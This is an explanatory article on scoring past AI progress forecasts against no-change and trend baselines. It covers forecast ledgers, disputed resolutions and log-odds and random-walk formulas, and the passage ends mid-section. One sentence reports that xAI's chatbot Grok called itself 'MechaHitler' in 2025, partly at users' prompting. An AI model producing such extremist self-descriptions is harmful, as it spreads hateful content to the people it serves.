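# Scoring past AI progress forecasts against simple trend baselines

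## What it means to score a forecast against a baseline

An AI progress forecast is a prediction of how capable, large or widely used AI systems will be at a later date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for the subject, traces the practice to the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, the founding meeting of AI research, where attendees answered a poll about future progress. For decades, forecasters usually tried to predict when machines would reach roughly human-level intelligence. No agreed measure tracks progress towards that, so nobody could tell along the way whether a forecaster was doing well. Since about 2016, forecasters have also made numerical, dated predictions about narrower developments, and many of those dates have now passed.

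Scoring a forecast means expressing as a number how far it was from what happened. Scoring it against a baseline means also scoring the forecast that a fixed, simple rule would have produced on the same day, and seeing which came closer. The rule requires no knowledge of AI, so if experts cannot do better than the rule, their expertise has not improved the forecast, even if the forecast was close.

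### Four kinds of target

Many forecasts are about the score AI will get on a given date on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of marking them. OSWorld, for example, consists of 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. When the website AI Digest ran a forecasting survey for 2025, the best AI system completed 24.5% of these tasks. The median forecast for the end of the year was 60%, and the actual best score was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of the survey's 421 responses.

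Other forecasts concern a growing quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model or a company's revenue. The same respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The starting figure was $4.7 billion, their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Such quantities have no ceiling at 100%, so comparing multiples makes more sense than comparing differences. The median forecast was for revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and it grew about 6.5-fold.

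A forecaster can also predict the year a milestone will be reached. In spring 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey, predicted when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy) and 2037 for the public. Some milestones are much harder for an outsider to check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding, and no company is likely to run that test.

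Finally, a forecaster can give the probability of an event. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. Both figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

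For any kind of target, someone has to rule on the outcome (the resolution), using criteria set before the forecast is made. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a question is ambiguous, people with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right.

### Points, distributions and calibration

Suppose a benchmark score is 40% today, and Ana forecasts 60% for the end of the year. Her single number is a point forecast. Ben gives part of a probability distribution. His median, or 50th percentile, is also 60%, but he adds a one-in-ten chance of a score below 50% and a one-in-ten chance of a score above 75%. Those two scores are his 10th and 90th percentiles, and the range between them is his 80% interval. If the score comes in at 72%, Ana's forecast and Ben's median are both 12 points too low, but 72% is inside Ben's interval.

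Ben could make his interval so wide that it never failed, so forecasters need to be calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Over twenty such questions, about sixteen outcomes should land inside his 80% intervals. If only ten do, he is overconfident, and if all twenty do, his intervals are too wide. Likewise, about three in ten of the events he calls 30% likely should happen. A single surprise, even an outcome given a 2.3% chance, is therefore weak evidence about any forecaster.

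How often forecasters' 80% intervals contain the true value varies by subject. Among AI Digest respondents who gave such intervals, Epoch AI found that 87.0% captured the true value on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, but only 57.7% did on revenue. The unweighted average across the survey's seven numerical questions is about 77%, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. But that average rests on only seven outcomes, because everyone who answered a given question was forecasting the same outcome.

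Headlines usually give a group's median forecast, which is the middle one when the members' own medians are ranked. The median doesn't show how unsure each member is or how much the members disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation in LEAP experts' forecasts and disagreement for 51%. Headlines also leave out conditions. In 2026 the median LEAP expert dated artificial general intelligence (AGI) to 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a limited cost. The forecast dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

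### Why an error needs a comparison

A forecast that misses by 10 points is poor if the score barely moved during the year, because repeating the old score would have been closer. If the score moved by 50 points, the same miss is a good result.

Two cases from the AI Digest survey show how much a baseline can affect the comparison between forecasts. The median forecast missed by 12.6 points on OSWorld and by 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Verified, where it was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. The SWE-Bench forecast was closer in points, but both forecasts missed by about a quarter of the rise in the best score over the period. The best score rose by 48 points on OSWorld and by 26 points on SWE-Bench, where it started at 55.0%.

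Before many people answered the survey, reported results for OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%. The score rose only 9.2 points from there in the year, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 9.2 points, compared with the forecasters' 7.1. The forecasters therefore beat the no-change baseline narrowly when it starts from 71.7%, but by a wide margin when it starts from the old 55%. Epoch AI notes that the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after its release, and that some respondents still reasoned from the old figure. A fair comparison has to fix the date of the forecast (its origin) and give the baseline everything public on that date and nothing later.

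### No change, and more of the same

Most comparisons use one of two baselines. The persistence baseline is the forecast that nothing changes, so a quantity keeps its latest known value and an event does not happen. The trend baseline is the forecast that change continues at its recent pace, which for most AI quantities means growth by the same factor each year. Each baseline has a version for each kind of target.

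| Target | No change | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score on a date | The best score so far | Improvement at the recent pace, flattening towards 100% |
| Growing quantity | The latest known value | Growth by the same factor per year |
| Year of a milestone | Not before the deadline | The year in which the trend line reaches the required level |
| Probability of an event | It does not happen | The chance that the trend reaches the required level in time, or the recent frequency of such events |

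Even a baseline as simple as no change is very hard to beat on some questions. The AI Digest respondents also forecast what share of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4% at the time, the median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. A no-change forecast would have been at least five times closer to the outcome than the median forecast was.

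One objection to the rule's success in such cases comes from the State of AI Report, an annual industry review that grades its own predictions: "Predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing." Since 2018, the report has recorded 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Whether that is good depends on how the rule would have scored on the same 69 predictions. If every prediction foretold something new, answering "no" throughout would have scored 43%, and bold predictions that come true more often than not are worth something. If some were safe bets, the report's score compares less favorably with the rule's.

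A no-change forecast is easy to beat when the quantity has risen for years. When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success, as measured by the evaluator METR, was one that takes a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours. Because this record can only rise unless METR revises its figures, both medians were then almost certain to be closer to the year-end result than the no-change forecast of 1.5 hours.

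METR found that its companion measure, the task length at 50% success, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote for the research organisation RAND, cites this figure. At that pace, 1.5 hours would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is also the experts' median forecast. Because the two forecasts were practically the same, the panel could not have scored much better than the trend on this question, whatever the outcome. A line fitted to the most recent data, which Sarma and colleagues say may show a faster pace, would have given a higher forecast.

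Simple trend lines have sometimes forecast AI progress well. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe this as an exception among AI forecasts, most of which had done badly, and suggest that the specific target helped. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) drew on studies of many technologies to report that a simple exponential trend often captures progress surprisingly well, but warned that the right measure to extend is not always easy to find. Some questions have no such measure, such as whether a company will make a one-off decision to change its safety rating for a model. For these, the only baselines left are a prediction of no change or a count of similar past events.

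Other baselines test narrower things. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* randomly shuffled the dates that researchers had given for various milestones. Beating the shuffled dates shows that the researchers had some idea which milestones would come sooner, but they could still have been badly wrong about the overall speed of progress.

### Who forecasts, and what they gain by it

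AI researchers mostly forecast in surveys. They know the technology, but Murphy and colleagues point out that many past surveys paid a flat fee or otherwise didn't tie pay to accuracy, so respondents lost nothing by answering carelessly or reporting what they hoped would happen. LEAP ties part of its pay to scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three LEAP surveys, while the median superforecaster spent 90.

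Superforecasters earned that title through accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, most of them finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency, and the company Good Judgment Inc has certified others since. Their reputation depends on accuracy, but a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI. The XPT also rewarded persuasive arguments alongside accuracy, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This gave superforecasters a second incentive, and persuasive forecasters are not always accurate.

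Public platforms such as Metaculus gather forecasts from a crowd, score members on accuracy and combine their answers. Funders commission some of the AI questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses a set that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Crowd forecasters are self-selected. AI Digest, for example, found its 421 respondents largely through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

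In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) concludes that markets resist manipulation because traders can profit by correcting wrong prices. Sarma and colleagues are less confident about distant questions, where few people trade, money stays locked up for years, and somebody with a stake in AI companies may want to move the price to promote a particular story about AI. Both views can be right, because correcting a price requires traders who are willing to wait for their money, and they are easier to find for a question about December than for one about 2040.

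Scenario writers describe a whole course of events, with dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, whose members also publish regular revisions of their timelines. Their pay doesn't depend on a scoring rule, and a vivid, specific story attracts more readers than a cautious one. Specific predictions also make their work easier to check.

AI laboratories have the best private information and the strongest reasons to slant it. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms that invest most often make the most aggressive claims about timing, so their spending is weak evidence for their forecasts. Laboratories can also help make their forecasts come true. A laboratory that forecasts its own spending is partly announcing a plan, which gives it an advantage over any trend line even if it has no foresight. AI systems now make forecasts too, at about the level of superforecasters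 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but the records from 2016 to 2026 mainly reflect human judgment.

### Three questions for every record

Forecasters who beat a no-change baseline at least foresaw that AI would progress, and roughly how far. Beating a trend baseline is harder because it requires foreseeing something that the past data did not already contain, such as an acceleration, a ceiling or a sudden jump. Separating the scores by type of question shows where forecasters beat the trend.

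An average over mixed questions can mislead. On the 38 XPT questions that have resolved, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that moved slowly. The 38 questions covered nuclear weapons and carbon capture as well as AI. They also included the Mathematical Olympiad, where the no-change rule was wrong and the forecasters were nearly as wrong because they gave very low probabilities.

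## Collecting the forecasts and settling what happened

To score a forecast, you need to know what the forecaster predicted, on what day, and how to tell whether it came true. A forecast ledger is a table that holds this information, with one row per forecast. If the ledger is complete, two people using it separately should get the same scores.

### The fields of the ledger

The table below lists the fields and fills them in for one question from AI Digest's 2025 survey, about the computer-use benchmark OSWorld.

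| Field | What to record | OSWorld example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Name or group, and how many people answered this question | 352 survey respondents |
| Origin date | The day of the forecast, or the survey's first and last days | 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 |
| Exact wording | The question and its fine print | "What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?" Best-of-several scores don't count |
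| Latest value known at the origin | The newest eligible figure, and the figure the forecaster saw | 24.5% |
| Median and interval | The middle forecast and the stated range | 60%; 127 respondents also gave a valid 80% interval |
| Resolution source and date | Who ruled, when, and on what evidence | AI Digest, January 2026: 72.6% |

The origin date can be hard to determine. AI Digest kept its survey open for seven weeks, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the forecasters on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Each group therefore needs its own baseline. Some forecasters publish the exact day they answered. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she registered her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before the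 o3 announcement.

The 2022 contests also collected their forecasts on different dates. Metaculus, Hypermind and the XPT all asked about MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The usual comparison uses the Metaculus forecast from 17 July, the Hypermind forecast from 14 August, and XPT forecasts from two stages, around July and October. That July, the model Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%, and some XPT participants seem to have given their first answers without knowing about it. One entrant in both Hypermind and the XPT, however, had learned GPT-4's score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams, months before the model was released, and so skipped the MMLU questions.

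The exact wording of a forecast should come from the original document, because summaries drop qualifications. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's blog reported that superforecasters expected AI to beat their score on the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out a caveat in the full report that some forecasters thought the test favored AI, partly because it compares many AI attempts with a human score frozen in 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the report does include the caveat.

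Forecasters also publish mistakes. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges that a graph released with the *AI 2027* scenario showed the wrong curve for AI's time horizon on coding tasks. Progress in 2025 was slower than the published curve but in line with the corrected one. The published curve belongs in the ledger because readers saw it at the time, and the corrected curve can have its own row with a note that it came later.

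An error in the latest known value is especially damaging, because both baselines start from it. AI Digest told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, was 35%. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explain that they had missed a US government test in which OpenAI's o1 scored 45%. The baseline should start from 45%, even though respondents were working from 35%.

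The starting value for SWE-Bench Verified, the coding benchmark, also needs correcting. Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the best score after o3, but Binksmith and colleagues rejected that result because it came from the best of five attempts. The best eligible score at the end of December 2024 was 62%. Under the survey's own rules, a no-change forecast would therefore have missed the outcome by 18.9 points, more than double the median forecast's error.

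Sometimes the starting value changes after the forecast. LEAP panelists saw an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, and the experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%. The researchers who made the estimate later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%, the middle of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. The same forecast implies ninefold growth from the figure the panel saw, but about fourfold growth from the revised one. The ledger should keep both figures, because the outcome may be measured with the revised method.

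The start and end values should also come from the same evaluator. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the survey's starting figure after o3 was 24%, which the organisers had estimated from OpenAI's own results. The final figure of 40.7% came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI notes that its own highest score for o3 was only about 18.7%, so part of the apparent change over the year may come from switching evaluators.

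The ledger must record which percentiles each forecaster gave for an interval. AI Digest invited 80% intervals, while LEAP collects 25th and 75th percentiles, which enclose only 50%. One entrant recalled that the software for an early version of the Hypermind contest capped how wide a forecast could be. If so, a narrow interval from that version may not show overconfidence.

The resolution field should record who resolved the question and any stake they had in it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project resolved the AI Digest questions and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard. The field should also show how complete the evidence was. AI Digest's question about RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, covered seven tasks, but the final score of 1.13 comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2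 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

### The public records

Most of the forecasts now available for such a ledger come from nine sources. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned the oldest of the contests in 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The number of people behind a crowd forecast varies greatly. For example, 12 people answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, while 352 answered the same question for AI Digest.

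| Record | Subject | Who answered | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, 2021 on | Best scores on four benchmarks each June, 2022 to 2025 | Users of the platform | Group distributions |
| Metaculus | Benchmarks, milestones and many other topics | Self-selected users, from a dozen upwards | The crowd's estimate |
| XPT, 2022 | AI, nuclear, biological and other risks | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | Group forecasts by question |
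| AI Impacts surveys, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Dates of milestones and of human-level AI | Published AI researchers: 352, 738 and 2,778 | Anonymised answers |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Five benchmarks, four risk ratings, revenue, public concern | 421 volunteers | Medians, charts and a leaderboard |
| AI Digest survey for 2026 | Benchmarks, revenue, AI's effect on productivity, public opinion | Volunteers, until 25 January 2026 | The questions |
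| LEAP, 2025 on | AI's abilities, adoption and effects | 339 experts at first release, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | All questions, with group forecasts |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A dated scenario, with 15 numerical predictions for 2025 | Its five authors | A spreadsheet of predictions and outcomes |
| State of AI Report, 2018 on | About ten events for the coming year | The report's authors | A dataset of all graded predictions |

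Group medians are enough to compare a median forecast with a baseline, but a scorer needs the individual answers to check calibration or to separate answers given before o3 from those given after.

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* concern computing power, so a plain average over all 15 largely measures the accuracy of the scenario's compute forecasts. The AI Futures Project prefers to average within each category first.

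### Selection bias

Collecting forecasts from memorable quotations distorts the record. People repeat a prediction that came true strikingly and forget the ones that failed, or they collect the failures of someone they want to embarrass.

Two collections of forecasts for 2025 mostly erred in opposite directions. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly roundup, found that most of the predictions it checked had overestimated AI's progress. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was too low on five of the seven numerical questions. The roundup describes its predictions as a convenience sample and suggests they ran high because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. The survey asked everyone the same questions, so its median included cautious answers as well as bold ones.

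Vague claims create a different bias, because nobody can mark them wrong. The State of AI Report's scorecard has an open forecast for 2027 that reads only "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI and no test for it. Leaving such claims out is unavoidable, but it protects forecasters who hedge, so a ledger should report how many unscorable claims each forecaster made.

Careful forecasters run into this problem too. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous. *AI 2027* forecast that by late 2025 there would be no more unprompted chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting, and the *AI 2027* forecasters could not say how much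 this counted against them.

Volunteers may also forecast better than colleagues who don't take part. In 2022, Steinhardt thought, from hallway conversations, that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the contest's forecasters did. A year later, experts who had registered formal forecasts were doing better than the generalists. He suspected that people who put their forecasts on record were more likely to be right, and also that a formal question with a small reward made them think harder. A good score for registered experts is therefore weak evidence about what a typical expert believes.

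To avoid selective quotation, the scorer enters every question from a survey or tournament, including the dull ones and those the organisers later cancelled, if possible before looking up the outcomes. For an individual forecaster, the scorer enters every dated prediction in a given document. The State of AI Report makes this easy because it publishes all its predictions and says it never edits the wording afterwards. Without the half credit for partial hits, its success rate falls from 57% to 48%, so a second grader could usefully check those partial hits against the original wording.

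Including every question from a set doesn't remove every bias. AI Digest's organisers chose developments that they considered important signs of rapid progress, so a forecasting record on those questions may not carry over to slower-moving parts of AI. Respondents can also be unrepresentative. In the AI Digest survey, 73% reported some experience in AI.

### Four disputed outcomes

People can disagree about how even a precise question resolved. When two rulings are both defensible, the ledger should record both so that the scorer can check whether the choice between them changes which forecast wins.

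The dispute over MATH was about whether models could use tools. Steinhardt's questions were about the best accuracy by any machine-learning system, and he resolved the one for 30 June 2023 at 69.6%. That August, researchers reported 84.3% with GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that can write and run programs. A reader asked why this shouldn't count towards later deadlines, since nothing in the text of the Metaculus version ruled it out. A member of the team behind the benchmark replied that the problems are meant to be solved without a calculator, and that the people who took the test for comparison had none. A program can try a thousand possible answers until one works, which tests the ability to write a short script more than the ability to solve the problem.

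That is a good reason to write the restriction into the question, but in early 2022 it appeared only in a comment under a related Metaculus question, where a forecaster could easily miss it. Steinhardt's forecast for June 2024 was 80.7%. AI had passed that score ten months early if code counted, but the best known score without code was still 11 points short. A rule about training data worked better because it was part of the official question. The paper that set the 69.6% record also reported a method that scored about 10 points higher, and Steinhardt excluded it because its training data broke the rules.

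In July 2025, OSWorld's developers released a new version of the test, OSWorld-Verified, which changed most of the tasks. According to Epoch AI, they have since rewritten the instructions for a further 10% of tasks, and another 10% depend on live web pages. The new version raised some scores and lowered others. Traders on the play-money prediction market Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from at most 28% on the original to about 36% on the new version, while an OpenAI system fell from 36% to about 31%. An outside review of the scenario, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had to add a correction after using the new version to grade a prediction about the old one.

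Lifland told the Manifold traders that the original version should decide the question, and that he might estimate the score or cancel the question if no score on that version was available. The traders also argued about systems that make several attempts. The rules banned grading every attempt and keeping the best, because the human testers had only one try. One trader, who had a bet on the question, argued that the rules allowed a system to choose among ten attempts without seeing the grades. Traders eventually treated the new version's scores as eligible, and the market resolved to the 70–80% bracket.

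Epoch AI's review first gave the result as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% without explanation. The revision doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also moved the AI result from below the human testers' 72.4% to just above it, and would have changed which Manifold traders won. The revision matters little for the comparison with a no-change forecast, which at 24.5% would have missed by more than 40 points either way.

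AI Digest asked whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a model with a "High" risk of persuading people, and the median forecast was 40%. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its system for rating dangerous abilities and dropped persuasion from it, so the organisers cancelled the question. Read literally, the question's answer was no, because OpenAI reported no such model. On that reading, the no-change baseline was exactly right, so cancelling the question removed a case where the baseline beat the median forecaster.

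The same revision replaced the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with one for biological and chemical risks only. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to cancel that question as well, but they later resolved it as "yes" after OpenAI raised its biological rating to "High". Both rulings are defensible, because this category had a close successor and the other had none. But respondents couldn't have known how the organisers would treat a change of categories. A clause covering changes to the rating system would have settled both cases.

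The LEAP dispute was over what the forecast meant. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match it. After readers objected, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

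The two statements can differ widely. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The institute scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would imply that she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Nobody can recover the experts' beliefs from the published figure without knowing how reliable they expect the panel to be. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question, so the answers probably mix two quantities.

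The Forecasting Research Institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's choices. In spring 2026, it used a clearer form for its question on AGI, asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. A vote can settle whether this happens, although the result still depends on the panel's judgment as well as on what AI can do.

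## Building the naive baselines

A scorer can use the origin date and starting value recorded in the ledger to calculate the baseline forecast a simple rule would have produced on the same day. The arithmetic is simple, but every rule requires the scorer to make some choices, and on some AI questions those choices change the baseline forecast several-fold.

### One series, five formulas

Suppose the best AI score on an invented benchmark rose like this:

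| June 2022 | Dec 2022 | June 2023 | Dec 2023 | June 2024 | Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 14% | 20% | 33% | 40% | 56% |

The forecast origin is the end of December 2024, and the target is the best score a year later. Each step is half a year, with m = 5 past steps in the window and τ = 2 steps ahead. S is the latest score, 56%, and S₀ is the score at the start of the window, 8%. L(p) = ln(p/(1−p)) is the log-odds of a score p.

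| Baseline | Formula | Forecast for December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | S | 56% |
| Linear drift | S + τ(S − S₀)/m | 75% |
| Log-linear | S × (S/S₀)^(τ/m) | 122% |
| Log-odds | L(S) + τ(L(S) − L(S₀))/m, converted back to a score | 79% |
| Random walk with drift, in log-odds | The log-odds forecast, with an interval | 79%, with an 80% interval from 71% to 85% |

A persistence forecast needs only the latest value. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (2026), a study of university admissions, notes that this rule often rivals complex methods when a series is short or its behaviour changes. Many AI benchmarks have short series whose behaviour changes.

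Linear drift adds the average past change for each step ahead. The invented score rose 48 points in five steps, or 9.6 per step, so two more steps bring it to 75.2%. This is the same as drawing a line through the first and last observations and extending it (*The forecasters’ toolbox*, University of New Mexico lecture slides), so the values in between make no difference. The line has no ceiling and would pass 100% in 2027.

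The log-linear baseline multiplies the score by a constant factor at each step, whereas linear drift adds a constant amount. The score grew sevenfold in five steps, or by a factor of about 1.48 per step, so two more steps would take it to 122%. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, but if the figures were a company's revenue in billions of dollars, $122 billion would be a sensible extrapolation.

The log-odds baseline also multiplies, but it multiplies the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. At 8%, the odds are 8 to 92, or 0.087. At 56%, they are 56 to 44, or 1.27, so they grew by a factor of about 1.71 per step. Two more steps bring them to 3.72, which corresponds to a score of 3.72/4.72, or 78.8%. As the score nears 100%, the same growth in the odds adds fewer and fewer points, so the forecast can never exceed 100%.

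### Putting an interval around the line

A scorer who wants to test a forecaster's interval needs one for the baseline too. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They assumed that the logarithm of a cost follows a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

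Here yₜ is the logarithm of the quantity at step t, and yₜ₋₁ is the logarithm one step earlier. The drift μ (mu) is the average change in the logarithm per step, and nₜ is a random shock, equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical size (standard deviation) of K. The forecast for τ steps ahead is yₜ + μτ. Converting this back from logarithms gives the median forecast of the quantity.

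In a forecast from an ordinary fitted trend line, shocks are temporary, so the series is expected to fall back to the line after an unusually good year. Shocks last in a random walk, and the forecast starts from the latest value of the series. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

The error of the forecast has two causes. New shocks pile up, adding K² to the variance at every step, or K²τ in all. The scorer also has to estimate μ from only m past changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecast multiplies μ by τ, it adds K²τ²/m. The total is

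K²(τ + τ²/m)

When the forecast horizon equals the length of the past window (τ = m), the two causes contribute equally to the uncertainty. At longer horizons, most of it comes from not knowing the true drift. Five past steps are therefore a weak basis for a forecast ten steps ahead, even if the trend never changes.

The scorer estimates K as the sample standard deviation of the m past changes, using m − 1 as the divisor. With so few changes, this estimate is uncertain too, which makes large misses more likely. Farmer and Lafond account for this by using Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With five past changes, an 80% interval extends 1.53 times K√(τ + τ²/m) on either side of the forecast. If the scorer knew K exactly, the multiplier would be 1.28.

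The same calculation works for a benchmark score with log-odds in place of logarithms, though Farmer and Lafond tested it only on costs. In the invented series, K is 0.163 and √(2 + 4/5) is 1.67, so the interval extends 0.42 on either side of the central forecast of 1.31. As scores, the interval runs from 71% to 85%.

That interval is probably too narrow. When Farmer and Lafond used five yearly changes to forecast their 53 technologies, the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Years of unusually fast improvement tended to follow one another, so the shocks cancelled out more slowly than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this tendency, and the predicted errors then matched the actual ones. A rougher correction is to widen the interval by a factor of √2, which in the example gives 67% to 87%.

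AI may be even harder to forecast. In the same data, technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. The logarithm of the cost of milk fell by 0.02 a year with shocks of about 0.02, while that of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year with shocks of 0.83. Unlike costs, AI records can't go backwards, so if the interval's lower end falls below the current record, the scorer should raise it to the record.

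### Baselines for events and dates

For a yes-or-no question, the persistence baseline is a probability of 0%. Some scoring rules give a wrong forecast of 0% an unlimited penalty, so scorers may prefer a small fixed probability such as 1%.

A base rate is the frequency of similar events in the past. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, gives the example of a student who adds up the problems in an assignment and expects it to take seven hours, although the last three assignments took between 12 and 16. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. By Epoch AI's figures, a model set a new ECI record in 12 of the 21 months from October 2024 to June 2026. The base rate for a new record in July 2026 was therefore 57%, and no model set one that month.

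If an event has never happened, its base rate is zero, so the base-rate baseline gives the same forecast as persistence. A traditional fix is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After k events in n years, the chance for the next year is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so an event that hasn't happened in four years gets a chance of one in six. That is high for an outlandish event. A scorer who uses the rule should use it for every event of the same kind.

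To estimate when a trend line will reach a milestone, as in the chess forecast for 1997, the scorer divides the distance from the latest value to the target by the average change per step, with both on the same scale. This gives the number of steps needed. In the invented series, the log-odds line reaches 90% after 3.6 steps, in October 2026. The linear line reaches it in the same month, but the log-linear line reaches it in August 2025.

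The random walk also gives the chance of reaching a level by a deadline. To find the chance of reaching at least 80% by December 2025, the scorer divides the log-odds distance between 80% and the forecast, which is 0.07, by K√(τ + τ²/m), which is 0.27. The result is 0.26. Under Student's t distribution, the chance of exceeding that value is 40%.

A scorer can also use a market price or an earlier survey's median as a baseline by copying it forward unchanged from the origin date. Such a baseline contains other people's judgment, so it isn't naive in the usual sense. Beating a market price is a harder test for a panel than beating a trend line, because it requires knowing something that traders missed. The scorer needs the price from the day the forecast was made, because a price from just after the o3 announcement would have an unfair advantage over earlier forecasts such as Cotra's.

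### Which measure, on which scale

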